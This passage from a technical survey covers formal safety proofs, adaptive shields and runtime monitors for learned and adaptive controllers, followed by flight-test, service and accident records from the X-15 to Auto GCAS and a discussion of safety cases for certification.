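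To analyse the learning, Tiwari assumed that f and β are unknown but constant. This makes the closed loop linear, and he proved it stable for all values of β, which implies that the weights stay bounded. He considers constant damage a reasonable assumption but constant β a strong one. The functions in β may include the aircraft's rates, which change in every manoeuvre.

In slides on the same project, Tiwari also derived an invariant that includes the weights: e² + bi² + c|L − L*|² ≤ d. The derivation assumes that some ideal weights L* would cancel the damage exactly, and the invariant applies only while e² is above a threshold. It therefore doesn't rule out the weights drifting while the error is small, as the gain did in the example above. In a simulation with a damaged wing and a learning rate of 10,000, adaptation greatly improved tracking but also caused high-frequency oscillations, especially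 in yaw. His model has no actuator lags, so his proofs cannot show whether such oscillations would be harmless on a real aircraft.

Other adaptive controllers estimate the damaged aircraft's parameters, often by recursive least squares, and compute the input from the estimates. Recursive least squares updates the estimate with each new measurement, in proportion to the error in the predicted output. Tiwari tried to prove that the estimate converges to the true parameters and found that it may not. Suppose the true parameters are (1, 1), the estimate is (0, 0), and every measurement is taken along the direction (1, −1). The true output is 1 − 1 = 0 and the predicted output is also 0, so the estimate never changes. With random fluctuations of 0.1% in such data, the estimate was still off by 10% after 10,000 updates. Tiwari found that the flight controller's data were close to this worst case.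 The attempted proof therefore led to a better design, in which the data are multiplied by a large constant before each update to speed up learning.

### Bounds that tighten as data arrive

The proofs so far account for the parameter estimate however it changes. Another approach is to prove safety for every parameter value in a range and use data to narrow the range.

The car's safe-distance condition contains the braking power B as a symbol. If the designer knows only that B ≥ 3 m/s², the guard must use 3, and at 20 m/s it allows full acceleration only when the obstacle is at least 83.75 m away. If measurements during the drive establish that B ≥ 4.5 m/s², this minimum distance falls to 59.25 m. The invariant is v² ≤ 2B₀d, where B₀ is the established lower bound. Raising B₀ enlarges the set of states that satisfy the invariant, so a car that was safe under the old bound is also safe under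 the new one.

However, the bound must be true. Suppose the guard is calculated for braking at 3 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s². If the car accelerates when it is at the distance limit, 83.75 m from the obstacle, then half a second later it is 73.5 m away and moving at 21 m/s. It now needs 88.2 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.6 m/s.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for guards of this kind. An expert writes a model in differential dynamic logic, leaving some quantities unknown, and states which bounds on them the controller may use. The compiler then generates the formulas to prove, which require that the controller preserve the invariant whenever the bounds are true, that some action always be permitted, and that a tighter bound never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. As with ModelPlex,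 all this happens before operation.

The running system updates the bounds statistically. Suppose each measurement of B has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The error has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 4.75 standard deviations, so a single reading of 5 m/s² supports only B ≥ 2.6. Averaging 25 independent readings makes the standard deviation five times smaller, so an average of 5 supports B ≥ 4.5. Each new bound adds its chance of being wrong, here one in a million, to a total that may not exceed a chosen limit ε. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε if the real system fits the model. Once the total reaches ε, the bounds stop improving but the guard keeps working.

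A learned program may choose which readings to average and how much of the budget to use, but it must make both choices before it receives the readings. Otherwise it could take a hundred readings and keep the most favourable one. For a similar reason, the system never reuses a reading in a later control cycle.

The unknown quantity may also vary from place to place. In one example, a train runs on a track whose slope is not known in advance but can change only at a limited rate. A slope measured 10 m back still gives a bound for the present position, loosened by the most the slope can change in 10 m. Averaging a few recent readings works best on irregular tracks with good sensors, while averaging many works best on smooth tracks with noisy sensors. The programs learned this strategy without being given it.

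The table shows results averaged over three training runs per task. The return is the total reward. The fixed shield uses the same proof but never updates its bounds.

| Simulated task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
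| Train, smooth tracks | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, in training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered nearly all the performance lost with the fixed one, except on the single hill, where it recovered about half. The robot with the fixed shield could never cross the river, because it could not use what its lamp revealed. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk up to the bank, switch on the lamp and follow the river until it saw the bridge. Shielding took less than 15% of the training time. Of the 32 formulas to prove, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

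All these simulations satisfied the models' assumptions, so they test the software and the method's usefulness more than its safety in the real world. For a car, the doubtful assumption is that B is constant. A bound of 4.5 m/s² learned on a dry road becomes false once it starts to rain, and lowering B₀ again may leave the car in a state that no longer satisfies the invariant.

### Discarding models that observations contradict

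*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts from a finite list of models, each with its own controller and safety proof. The system takes only actions that are safe according to every model on the list, and it removes a model when an observation contradicts it. Suppose the list for the car contains B = 3, 4 and 5. At first the car must keep the distances for B = 3. When it brakes fully for half a second and slows by 2.5 m/s, only B = 5 remains, and the required distance at 20 m/s falls from 83.75 m to 54.35 m.

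The safety proof is by induction. If one of the models is accurate, no observation contradicts it, so it stays on the list. Every action the learner takes is then safe according to an accurate model, and therefore safe. The learner can also choose safe actions that help it tell the models apart. If such an action exists in every state for each wrong model, the learner eventually rules out all the wrong models with probability 1.

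Fulton and Platzer produce the list with what they call verification-preserving model updates, which change the model, the controller and the proof together. For example, one update replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle, and adds the steps about circular motion to the proof script. Other updates add a disturbance or replace a symbol with a measured value.

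In a simulation of cruise control with an unknown error in the acceleration, the method had no crashes during 1,000 training episodes. Justified speculative control, the same researchers' earlier method, uses a single model and had 204 crashes.

The result depends on having an accurate model on the list. If the car's brakes deliver 2.5 m/s², one hard stop contradicts all three models. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, so once the list is empty, it allows every action. A practical version should switch to a fallback when no models remain. A single noisy reading can also remove the accurate model. Feng and colleagues account for noise explicitly, but their bounds can still exclude the truth, with a probability limited by the budget.

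### Control barrier functions with an estimate inside

A control barrier function can account for the error in an estimate in the same way as V. Take the plant dx/dt = ax + u again and require x ≤ 1, so that the margin is h = 1 − x. Let the controller pick only inputs u ≤ −âx, which would keep x from rising if the estimate were right, and let it update the estimate by dâ/dt = γx. Consider

H = h − k²/(2γ).

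The error in the estimate can reduce h at a rate of at most kx, but the second term then grows at the same rate, so H never falls. With |k(0)| ≤ 2 and γ = 100, the second term initially has a magnitude of at most 0.02. If x starts at 0.98 or below, H starts at zero or above, and x never exceeds 1.

Andrew Taylor and Aaron Ames introduced adaptive control barrier functions in 2019. Their condition forbids any input that the controller predicts will reduce the margin, so a car could not drive towards an obstacle even from a kilometre away. In 2020 Brett Lopez, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Jonathan How relaxed the condition so that the system may approach the limit up to a small buffer. The buffer is K²/(2γ), where K is the largest estimation error consistent with the data. In the example it is 0.02 at first, and it shrinks to 0.005 if measurements reduce the largest possible error from 2 to 1.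 Like the classical argument, this one assumes a constant a and exact measurements, and a large γ again makes the bound look better than it may be on a real plant.

### Repairing a certificate after the surroundings change

Sometimes the plant stays the same and the unsafe set grows, for example when a rockfall blocks part of a mine where a robot works. The robot's neural certificate was valid for the old unsafe set and says nothing useful about the new one. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, draw a box around the new obstacle and replace the certificate only inside it. They try the cheapest repair first:

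1. Keep the controller and change only the last layer of the certificate's network.
2. If that fails, adjust the controller as well.
3. If that fails too, retrain both inside the box.

Changing the last layer is quick because the certificate's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. With those outputs fixed, the conditions at each grid point are linear in the weights, so a linear program can find weights that satisfy them. The conditions must hold with a margin at the grid points so that they also hold at the states in between. If a condition's value can change by at most 5 per metre and no state is more than 1 cm from a grid point, a margin of 0.05 is enough. A final check covers runs that cross the edge of the box, where the proof switches between the old and new certificates.

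The table shows repair times for three obstacles added one after another.

| System | Full retraining, 1st obstacle | Repair, 1st | Repair, 2nd | Repair, 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| Benchmark B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

Full retraining never finished within two hours for a second or third obstacle. Where retraining did succeed, Lv and colleagues report that repair was 17.3 times faster on average, based on three cases with factors of 22, 26 and 3.5. Later repairs are faster because they start from the previous repaired certificate. After five new obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's.

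For the pendulum's third obstacle, reducing the box margin to 60% of the standard one made repair impossible, and increasing it to 140% forced local retraining, which took 863 seconds.

Ten seconds is far too slow for an obstacle that appears in front of a moving car, so the system needs another way to stay safe during the repair, such as stopping. The method is better suited to lasting changes, since each change needs only one repair. Over 200 runs of benchmark B1 with three new obstacles, repairing once per obstacle took 96 seconds of computing in total, while a shield that intervened on every run took 573 seconds. The method also assumes that the sensors have outlined the obstacle correctly and that the equations of motion are known.

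### When the model itself comes from data

Many plants have no reliable equations. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover the equations from a single recorded run. They assume that the next state is a combination of known terms with unknown coefficients. Suppose the terms are x and x³, so the next state is px + qx³, and the recorded states are 1, 0.6 and 0.3216. Then p + q = 0.6 and 0.6p + 0.216q = 0.3216, which gives p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. A solver can then check a neural certificate against these equations over the whole state space. The certificate's value may rise by a limited amount at each step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than it was at the start of them.

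The proof guarantees that the system never reaches an unsafe state, rather than giving a probability, but it requires noise-free data and a complete list of terms. An error of 0.01 in the last reading, making it 0.3316, would give q = 0.074, and the proof would then apply to the wrong plant. Wooding and colleagues say that the method can be extended to noisy data.

They contrast their method with the scenario approach, which checks the conditions at randomly drawn samples. Suppose a certificate is fixed first, and the conditions then hold at all of 14,000 independently drawn states. If the conditions failed on more than 0.1% of states, the chance of this result would be less than one in a million. This gives at least 99.9999% confidence that they hold on at least 99.9% of states. A certificate fitted to the same samples needs more of them for the same guarantee. The 3/n rule for testing rests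 on the same calculation and has the same weakness, because a run may pass through the remaining 0.1%. A claim about all states requires an additional assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the conditions can change between samples.

With such an assumption, the guarantee weakens from "never" to "never, with probability at least 1 − δ". This probability is over the random errors in the data, though it is easy to misread as a failure rate per trip. If the 25 readings of B were unusually misleading, the car has a false bound and is at risk on every trip until someone corrects it. If each of a million cars has a one-in-a-million chance of a false bound, about one of them will probably have one. The figure also assumes that the errors are independent and of a known size. A sensor that always reads 10% too high violates this assumption, and averaging more readings does not remove the error.

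A plant with random behavior needs a different kind of certificate. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a function B of the state (here not the braking power) that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of B. If B starts at 0.05, the system stays safe with probability at least 95%.

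A learned B may lack these properties or lose them when conditions change. Their monitor tests the condition on the average during operation, using an imaginary bet. It starts with one unit of money and, before each step, sets a stake on B rising. The money grows in proportion to the stake and the rise if B rises, and shrinks if B falls. When the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm at 20 units, which happens in at most 5% of episodes with a valid certificate, even though the monitor checks after every step.

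This limits false alarms but not missed ones. Cao and colleagues stress that the monitor looks for evidence against the certificate and does not predict danger. The stakes are capped to keep the money from going negative, so a steady rise in B multiplies the money by no more than it multiplies B. If B starts at 0.05 and climbs without a break, the alarm cannot come before B reaches 1, when the system may already be in an unsafe state. The monitor does better when B repeatedly rises and falls in a predictable pattern. If B doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 five times and the monitor stakes nothing during the falls, the money can reach 32 units and trigger an alarm, although B never exceeds 0.2.

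The monitor was also tested on a robot controller that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into actions. This controller is far too large for the other methods in this section. Having the alarm trigger a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

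## What flight tests, service and accidents show

Pilots flew with an adaptive controller in the early 1960s, before engineers could prove much about such controllers. The record since then covers adaptive controllers, guards, proved designs and ordinary redundant systems. Most of the problems began with something the designers had assumed.

### The third X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used to study flight at several times the speed of sound. Only the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, which adjusted its own gain. The gain determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error. Near the top of the climb, the surfaces have to move a long way in the thin air, but lower down the same movements would make the aircraft respond violently. The controller raised the gain until it detected a small oscillation and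 then lowered the gain slightly, so it always worked near the edge of instability. Nobody had proved that this rule would keep the aircraft stable.

On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew the X-15 to 266,000 feet. According to NASA, an electrical disturbance during the climb distracted him and slightly degraded the controls, and a planned rocking of the wings went two or three times too far. The nose drifted off its heading and the aircraft began to spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin but was then in an upside-down dive at Mach 4.7. As the air thickened, the adaptive controller made the aircraft oscillate, and the pitching grew until the aircraft broke up near 65,000 feet, killing Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew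 member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Air at 65,000 feet is about 1,100 times as dense as air at 230,000 feet, so a gain that suits the top of such a dive is far too high at the bottom. The controller failed to lower the gain in time.

Accounts of the accident differ over the cause. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the official investigation found that technical problems had added to the pilot's workload and that vertigo had contributed. A NASA report that Edwards Air Force Base quotes attributes the accident to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Both explanations can be right, since the first concerns how Adams lost control and the second why he could not get it back. The controllers that Rohrs and colleagues simulated in the 1980s also lacked robustness.

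The aircraft had completed 64 flights before this one. By the 3/n rule, 64 flights without a loss support only an upper bound on the loss rate of about one in 21 flights, and even that assumes every flight is equally demanding.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the original controller. They also designed a replacement controller and gave a proof for it. The simulation is good evidence that the original controller could have caused the oscillation, but weaker evidence that the replacement would have saved Adams, because the proof covers only the modelled aircraft and a model is least reliable in a hypersonic spin.

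### Neural adaptation on the F-15

NASA later used a modified F-15 to test the kind of neural adaptive control design that Tiwari analysed. The pilot could return to the conventional controls at any time. In one series of flights, software froze one of the two movable tail surfaces to imitate damage. Pilots then flew in formation, both with and without the neural network's corrections.

John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but that in roll the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it.

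Tiwari's proofs are consistent with this result, because his model takes the pilot's command as given. In formation flight, the pilot reacts to the aircraft's motion and so is also part of the closed loop. A proof that excludes this oscillation would need assumptions about how pilots react, which are hard to justify for a damaged aircraft.

The flights showed that a neural network could adapt on a real fighter and sometimes help. They could not show how it would handle real damage, which may change the aircraft in ways that a frozen tail surface does not.

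### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, which steers fighter jets away from the ground, is the clearest example of a guard in regular service. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The human pilot acts as the unverified controller and can override the system.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

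The evidence for the system comes mainly from testing and service. According to Air Combat Command, the tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, the 3/n rule would give a failure rate below about one in 560. This falls far short of the standard for airliners, but a system that fails once in 560 emergencies would still prevent nearly all the crashes it is meant to prevent.

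The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may be older than the other. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, a forecast that the number of saves alone cannot confirm.

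What counts as a save is not always clear. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents with F-22s. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin, following an analysis by another Defense Department office, accepted only one. In the 2016 incident, the software only sounded a warning, and the disoriented pilot recovered the aircraft. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system that uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. A pilot who drops below that altitude may still be well above the ground, which makes it harder to tell whether a crash was coming.

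At least one F-16 has crashed after losing Auto GCAS in flight. In May 2023, the aircraft had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after taking off into cloud in South Korea. Within half a minute it lost its inertial navigation, Auto GCAS and the horizon lines on the pilot's display, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The backup horizon also gave wrong readings. The pilot came out of the cloud too low and too steep to recover, and ejected at 710 feet.

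The same fault disoriented the pilot and disabled Auto GCAS, which should have protected him. Nothing suggests that Auto GCAS made a wrong decision. A safety theorem for a guard assumes that the guard is running and has correct measurements, so such a theorem would not have applied to this flight. An estimate of how much a guard reduces risk must account for how often the failures that create the danger also disable the guard.

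A second F-16 crashed off South Korea that December, after its navigation unit failed and the backup indicator misled the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) does not mention Auto GCAS, which needs precise navigation data and so may well have been disabled by this failure too.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test experimental controllers. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, when the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners carried out 12 test flights. Test pilots stay on board and can disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist (2026).

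In a later programme, an AI system learned to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports over 100 test points in which the system directly controlled the aircraft. When its behaviour in flight needed correcting, engineers recreated the behaviour in simulation and sent an updated version of the system to the aircraft within hours.

Fast updates make development easier, but test hours from one version count towards the next only if someone can justify it. A theorem proved about a guard would cover every version.

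In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. It gives no figure for pilot interventions, but even if there were none, 27 successes would only support a failure rate below about one in nine.

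A separate experiment, HAVE HOLIDAYS, evaluated updated safety constraints meant to keep an autonomous agent within limits set by the operator. These constraints are closer to the guards described in earlier sections, but DefenseScoop reports neither a proof for them nor any test results. So far, the X-62A record shows that learned controllers can fly a fighter under supervision, but it includes no flights in which a proved guard replaced the safety pilot.

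### A driverless metro and a collision-avoidance system

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. Matra Transport developed the line's safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers begin with an abstract description of what the software must do, including its invariants, and turn it into code in small steps. At each step they prove that the more detailed version satisfies the previous one.

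The project produced about 86,000 lines of code in the Ada programming language and 27,800 conditions to prove. A program proved most of them automatically, and people had to guide the proofs of about 8%. The developers were confident enough to drop unit tests, which check each part of a program separately. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, wrote in 2006 that neither the later tests nor the years of service had revealed a bug in the proved software.

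This is probably the strongest service record for a proved control system, although several things besides the proof contributed to it. People had to check that the first abstract description matched the railway's actual requirements. The computer attached check codes to its data to detect hardware errors, which the proof does not cover. A train with a doubtful computer can also stop, which is nearly always safe but isn't an option for an aircraft in flight.

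Proof can also be used to look for mistakes in a design that someone else has produced by other means. One example is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. (The ACAS Xu networks discussed earlier belong to a version for unmanned aircraft.) The designers of ACAS X computed a large table of advice by optimisation, using a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

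For each type of advice, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues defined a region of positions and speeds and used KeYmaera to prove that following the advice from anywhere in that region avoids a near collision. The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed and that the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set acceleration. They then compared the regions with the table in a development version of ACAS X and found states in which the system gave advice that could lead to a near collision.

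Such a counterexample may not be a programming error, because the optimisation balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts and can accept a bad outcome in a very unlikely state. An average over millions of simulated encounters can hide such a state, but the comparison lets designers find it while they can still change the table. The comparison cannot show that pilots will follow the advice as quickly as the theorem assumes.

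### Bugs in verified software

A proof about a control rule does not directly cover the program that carries it out. A compiler must also translate that program into instructions for the processor. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour.

A 2011 study by Xuejun Yang and colleagues allows an unusually fair comparison between proved and unproved software. They wrote a program that generates random C programs, compiled these with many compilers, and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

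CompCert also had errors at first. Some were in its front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not yet cover. Another arose because the proof relied on a description of the processor that left out a limit on one instruction, which had room for only a 16-bit number, so CompCert sometimes produced numbers that did not fit. After its developers fixed the errors, tests using about six years of processor time found no further wrong translations. The proved middle part of CompCert had none of the optimisation bugs that the study found in the other compilers.

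In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which implement the sort of protocol that appeared in the section on induction. By reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols themselves. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Most of these parts are small, so the researchers built a testing toolkit that focuses on them. It could detect 13 of the bugs.

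In both studies, proof removed the kinds of error it targeted, but testing was still needed where the proof's coverage ended. For a car with a braking rule that has been proved safe, tests should concentrate on the code that reads the distance sensor, converts its units and sends the command to the brakes.

### When monitoring and redundancy fail

Guards depend on code that decides whether a measurement is believable and whether a component still works. Three incidents on airliners without learned controllers show how that code can go wrong.

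On 12 May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, slowed too much near West Palm Beach, Florida, and stalled. It rolled violently and lost more than 3,000 feet before the crew recovered, and one passenger was seriously hurt. During the upset the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced this to a check on the displays' input data. The software treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and restarted itself, although the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

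The plausibility check made sense for normal flight, but it removed the pilots' instruments in the kind of emergency where the pilots needed them most. A guard for a learned controller could fail in the same way. If it discards every measurement that looks impossible for a vehicle behaving normally, it will stop working once the controller has done something extreme.

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power for lack of fuel towards the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks still held plenty. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) explains the British investigators' findings. Two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one sent its commands over a shared data line. Both had known faults that still allowed the aircraft to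 fly. The computer judged healthier calculated the right commands but could no longer send anything over the line, so the pumps never received them. The backup did not step in because it was designed to act only if both computers reported failure.

Rushby points out that checking each part against its detailed requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong. He suggests monitoring a requirement closer to what the aircraft needs, for example that the pumps run at least once an hour. The one-hour deadline makes this a safety property, so a monitor could have raised the alarm well before the tanks ran dry.

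On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up unexpectedly after leaving Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported that it climbed about 3,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, close to a stall. The unit that measured the aircraft's motion contained several accelerometers so that it could tolerate failures. One had failed in 2001, and the unit had kept working without it. When a second one failed, a software error let the unit use data from the first again. Rushby describes the error as a false assumption in the restart procedure that at most one accelerometer would be faulty.

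Rushby (2008) uses this incident in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* as an example of an assumption that is hard to monitor. If the unit could always tell which accelerometers were faulty, it would not have needed the assumption. In *Runtime Certification*, he proposes a less direct test: recording how the software behaves during thorough testing and reporting any departure from that pattern in flight. A departure may only mean that the tests missed a harmless case, so he recommends logging it instead of triggering a recovery.

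A proof of the accelerometer software under the assumption "at most one is faulty" could have been correct and still not applied to this flight. The fault in 2001 had already used up the redundancy, and the aircraft kept flying for another four years. The age of a known fault therefore matters to a safety argument, because a second fault could occur on each additional flight.

### What goes unrecorded

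Dramatic events are more likely to be published than minor ones. A crash leads to an investigation, and a fighter that pulls itself out of a dive makes a memorable video, but a guard's needless two-second intervention may go unrecorded. The published counts of Auto GCAS saves do not include the number of activations, the hours flown or the time during which the system was unavailable, so one can't calculate how often it acts needlessly or fails when needed.

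Needless interventions matter because they make people stop trusting the system. Earlier ground-collision systems on the F-16 only sounded an alarm, and according to Time, they did not greatly reduce crashes because of frequent false alarms and pilots who were too absorbed to react. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that Auto GCAS test pilots cared a great deal about whether the system would interfere with normal flying. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), F-16 pilots generally trusted the system and tended to blame its faults on hardware. The study also found that a display cue warning of an approaching activation might change how pilots fly. If it does, comparing crash rates before and after installation would measure that change as well as the effect of the automatic recoveries.

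Counts of saves can also include aircraft that would have survived anyway. In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. He woke after repeated radio calls from another pilot and flew home (NOWnews, *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026). Taiwan had not yet installed Auto GCAS, but if the system had been on board and had acted a moment before he woke, the flight would probably have counted as a save.

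A guard might not have prevented a crash that happened without one. After another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, one former pilot told NOWnews that installing Auto GCAS earlier might have prevented several of the country's losses. Another warned against blaming this crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

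## Using a proof in the case for operating an adaptive system

Rushby describes certification as a judgement that deploying a system in a given setting will not pose an unacceptable risk. Aviation authorities traditionally make this judgement about a finished product, but some of an adaptive controller's behaviour depends on what it learns in flight. A proof may cover that behaviour in advance, but the authority still needs a reason to accept the proof and separate evidence for all its assumptions.

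### Correct software and safe software

Developers of software for civil aircraft normally follow the standard DO-178, whose version B appeared in 1992 and version C in 2011. They write requirements, test the code against them, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a program brakes when an obstacle is near and the car is moving, one pair of tests must show that changing only whether the obstacle is near can change whether the program brakes. Another pair must show the same for whether the car is moving.

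This works for rules that a person wrote. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test exercises every neuron of a network to some degree, so complete coverage doesn't show that the testing was thorough. It is also impossible to trace an individual weight back to a written requirement.

According to Rushby, the requirements for a fully adaptive controller are deliberately incomplete. If engineers could specify the right response to every kind of damage, the controller would have nothing to learn. The standard expects complete requirements, so the developer has no clear way to comply.

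Even full compliance would show only that the software matches its requirements. Engineers analyse hazards for the aircraft and its systems, but only down to the top-level software requirements. If those are wrong, software that meets them can still be dangerous, as the A340 with the starved engines showed. It is also hard to define "correct" for a network whose weights keep changing, whereas "the aircraft never exceeds its structural limits" has a clear meaning whatever the weights are.

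Rushby accepts that the standard incorporates lessons from many earlier systems and works well in fields that change slowly. But in his talk on certifying for the unexpected, he questions whether the written rules alone have kept aircraft safe. He suggests that conservative habits and a strong safety culture may also have contributed, and that outsourcing and rapid innovation are eroding both.

### Arguing about hazards directly

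Rushby's alternative is a safety case, which sets out claims about safety, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A standard usually specifies only the evidence, so the reader has to guess what each test is supposed to establish. Safety cases began in Britain after inquiries into petrochemical disasters.

He proposes writing as much of the argument as possible as theorems that rule out particular hazards under stated assumptions. The developer then treats each assumption as a further claim. What supports it, what could make it false, and what would happen then? Some assumptions can also be monitored in operation. For the car and the obstacle, the result might look like this:

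| Assumption | Evidence before driving | Check while driving |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least B | brake tests on the worst permitted surface | compare the measured deceleration with the command |
| The controller decides at least every T seconds | analysis of the longest running time | an independent timer |
| The readings of d and v are correct | calibration and sensor trials | compare different kinds of sensor |
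| The obstacle does not move | limits on where the car may drive | track the obstacle between readings |

The first check may detect a wet road only when the car is already too close to stop, because the car can measure its braking force only by braking. Braking lightly now and then would be of limited help, because a light test shows only that the brakes can deliver that light force. The designer may have to assume the wet-road value from the start.

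A violated assumption isn't always dangerous, since weak brakes do no harm on an empty road. Rushby therefore allows responses that range from recording the violation to starting a recovery. Sensors can't check some other assumptions, such as the one about faulty accelerometers on the Boeing 777.

Rushby argues that the doubts in a safety case are about facts, which the developer can state as assumptions. A program can then check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and experts can spend their time judging whether the assumptions are plausible. This is his reply to the common objection that a long safety argument can look convincing and still contain a flaw. He is also replying to some supporters of safety cases who think formal logic is the wrong tool and prefer the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which conclusions carry qualifiers such as "presumably".

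Part of the case can be completed while the system is running. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this called ENTRUST. Before deployment, engineers write an incomplete assurance case and verify the program that will choose between configurations. Whenever conditions change, the system analyses the available configurations, selects one and automatically adds the new evidence to the case. In one of the paper's two examples, an underwater vehicle switches its sensors on and off and changes its speed.

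This adaptation is high-level. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct and that the vehicle's low-level control already works, so ENTRUST would not justify a flight controller that adjusts its gains many times a second.

### What failed proofs revealed about a self-checking pair

Rushby demonstrates his approach on a self-checking pair, a common design for detecting computer faults. Two computers receive the same sensor data, and each calculates a command. A checker passes on the first computer's command and raises a permanent fault flag if the two commands ever differ. The claim to prove is that, as long as the flag is down, the command it passes on is the one a faultless computer would give.

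He leaves the control law unspecified except that it must give equal outputs for equal inputs, so the result holds for any such law. A faulty computer may output anything except the correct value. He then tries to prove the claim in stages by k-induction and uses each failed attempt to identify an assumption the proof needs.

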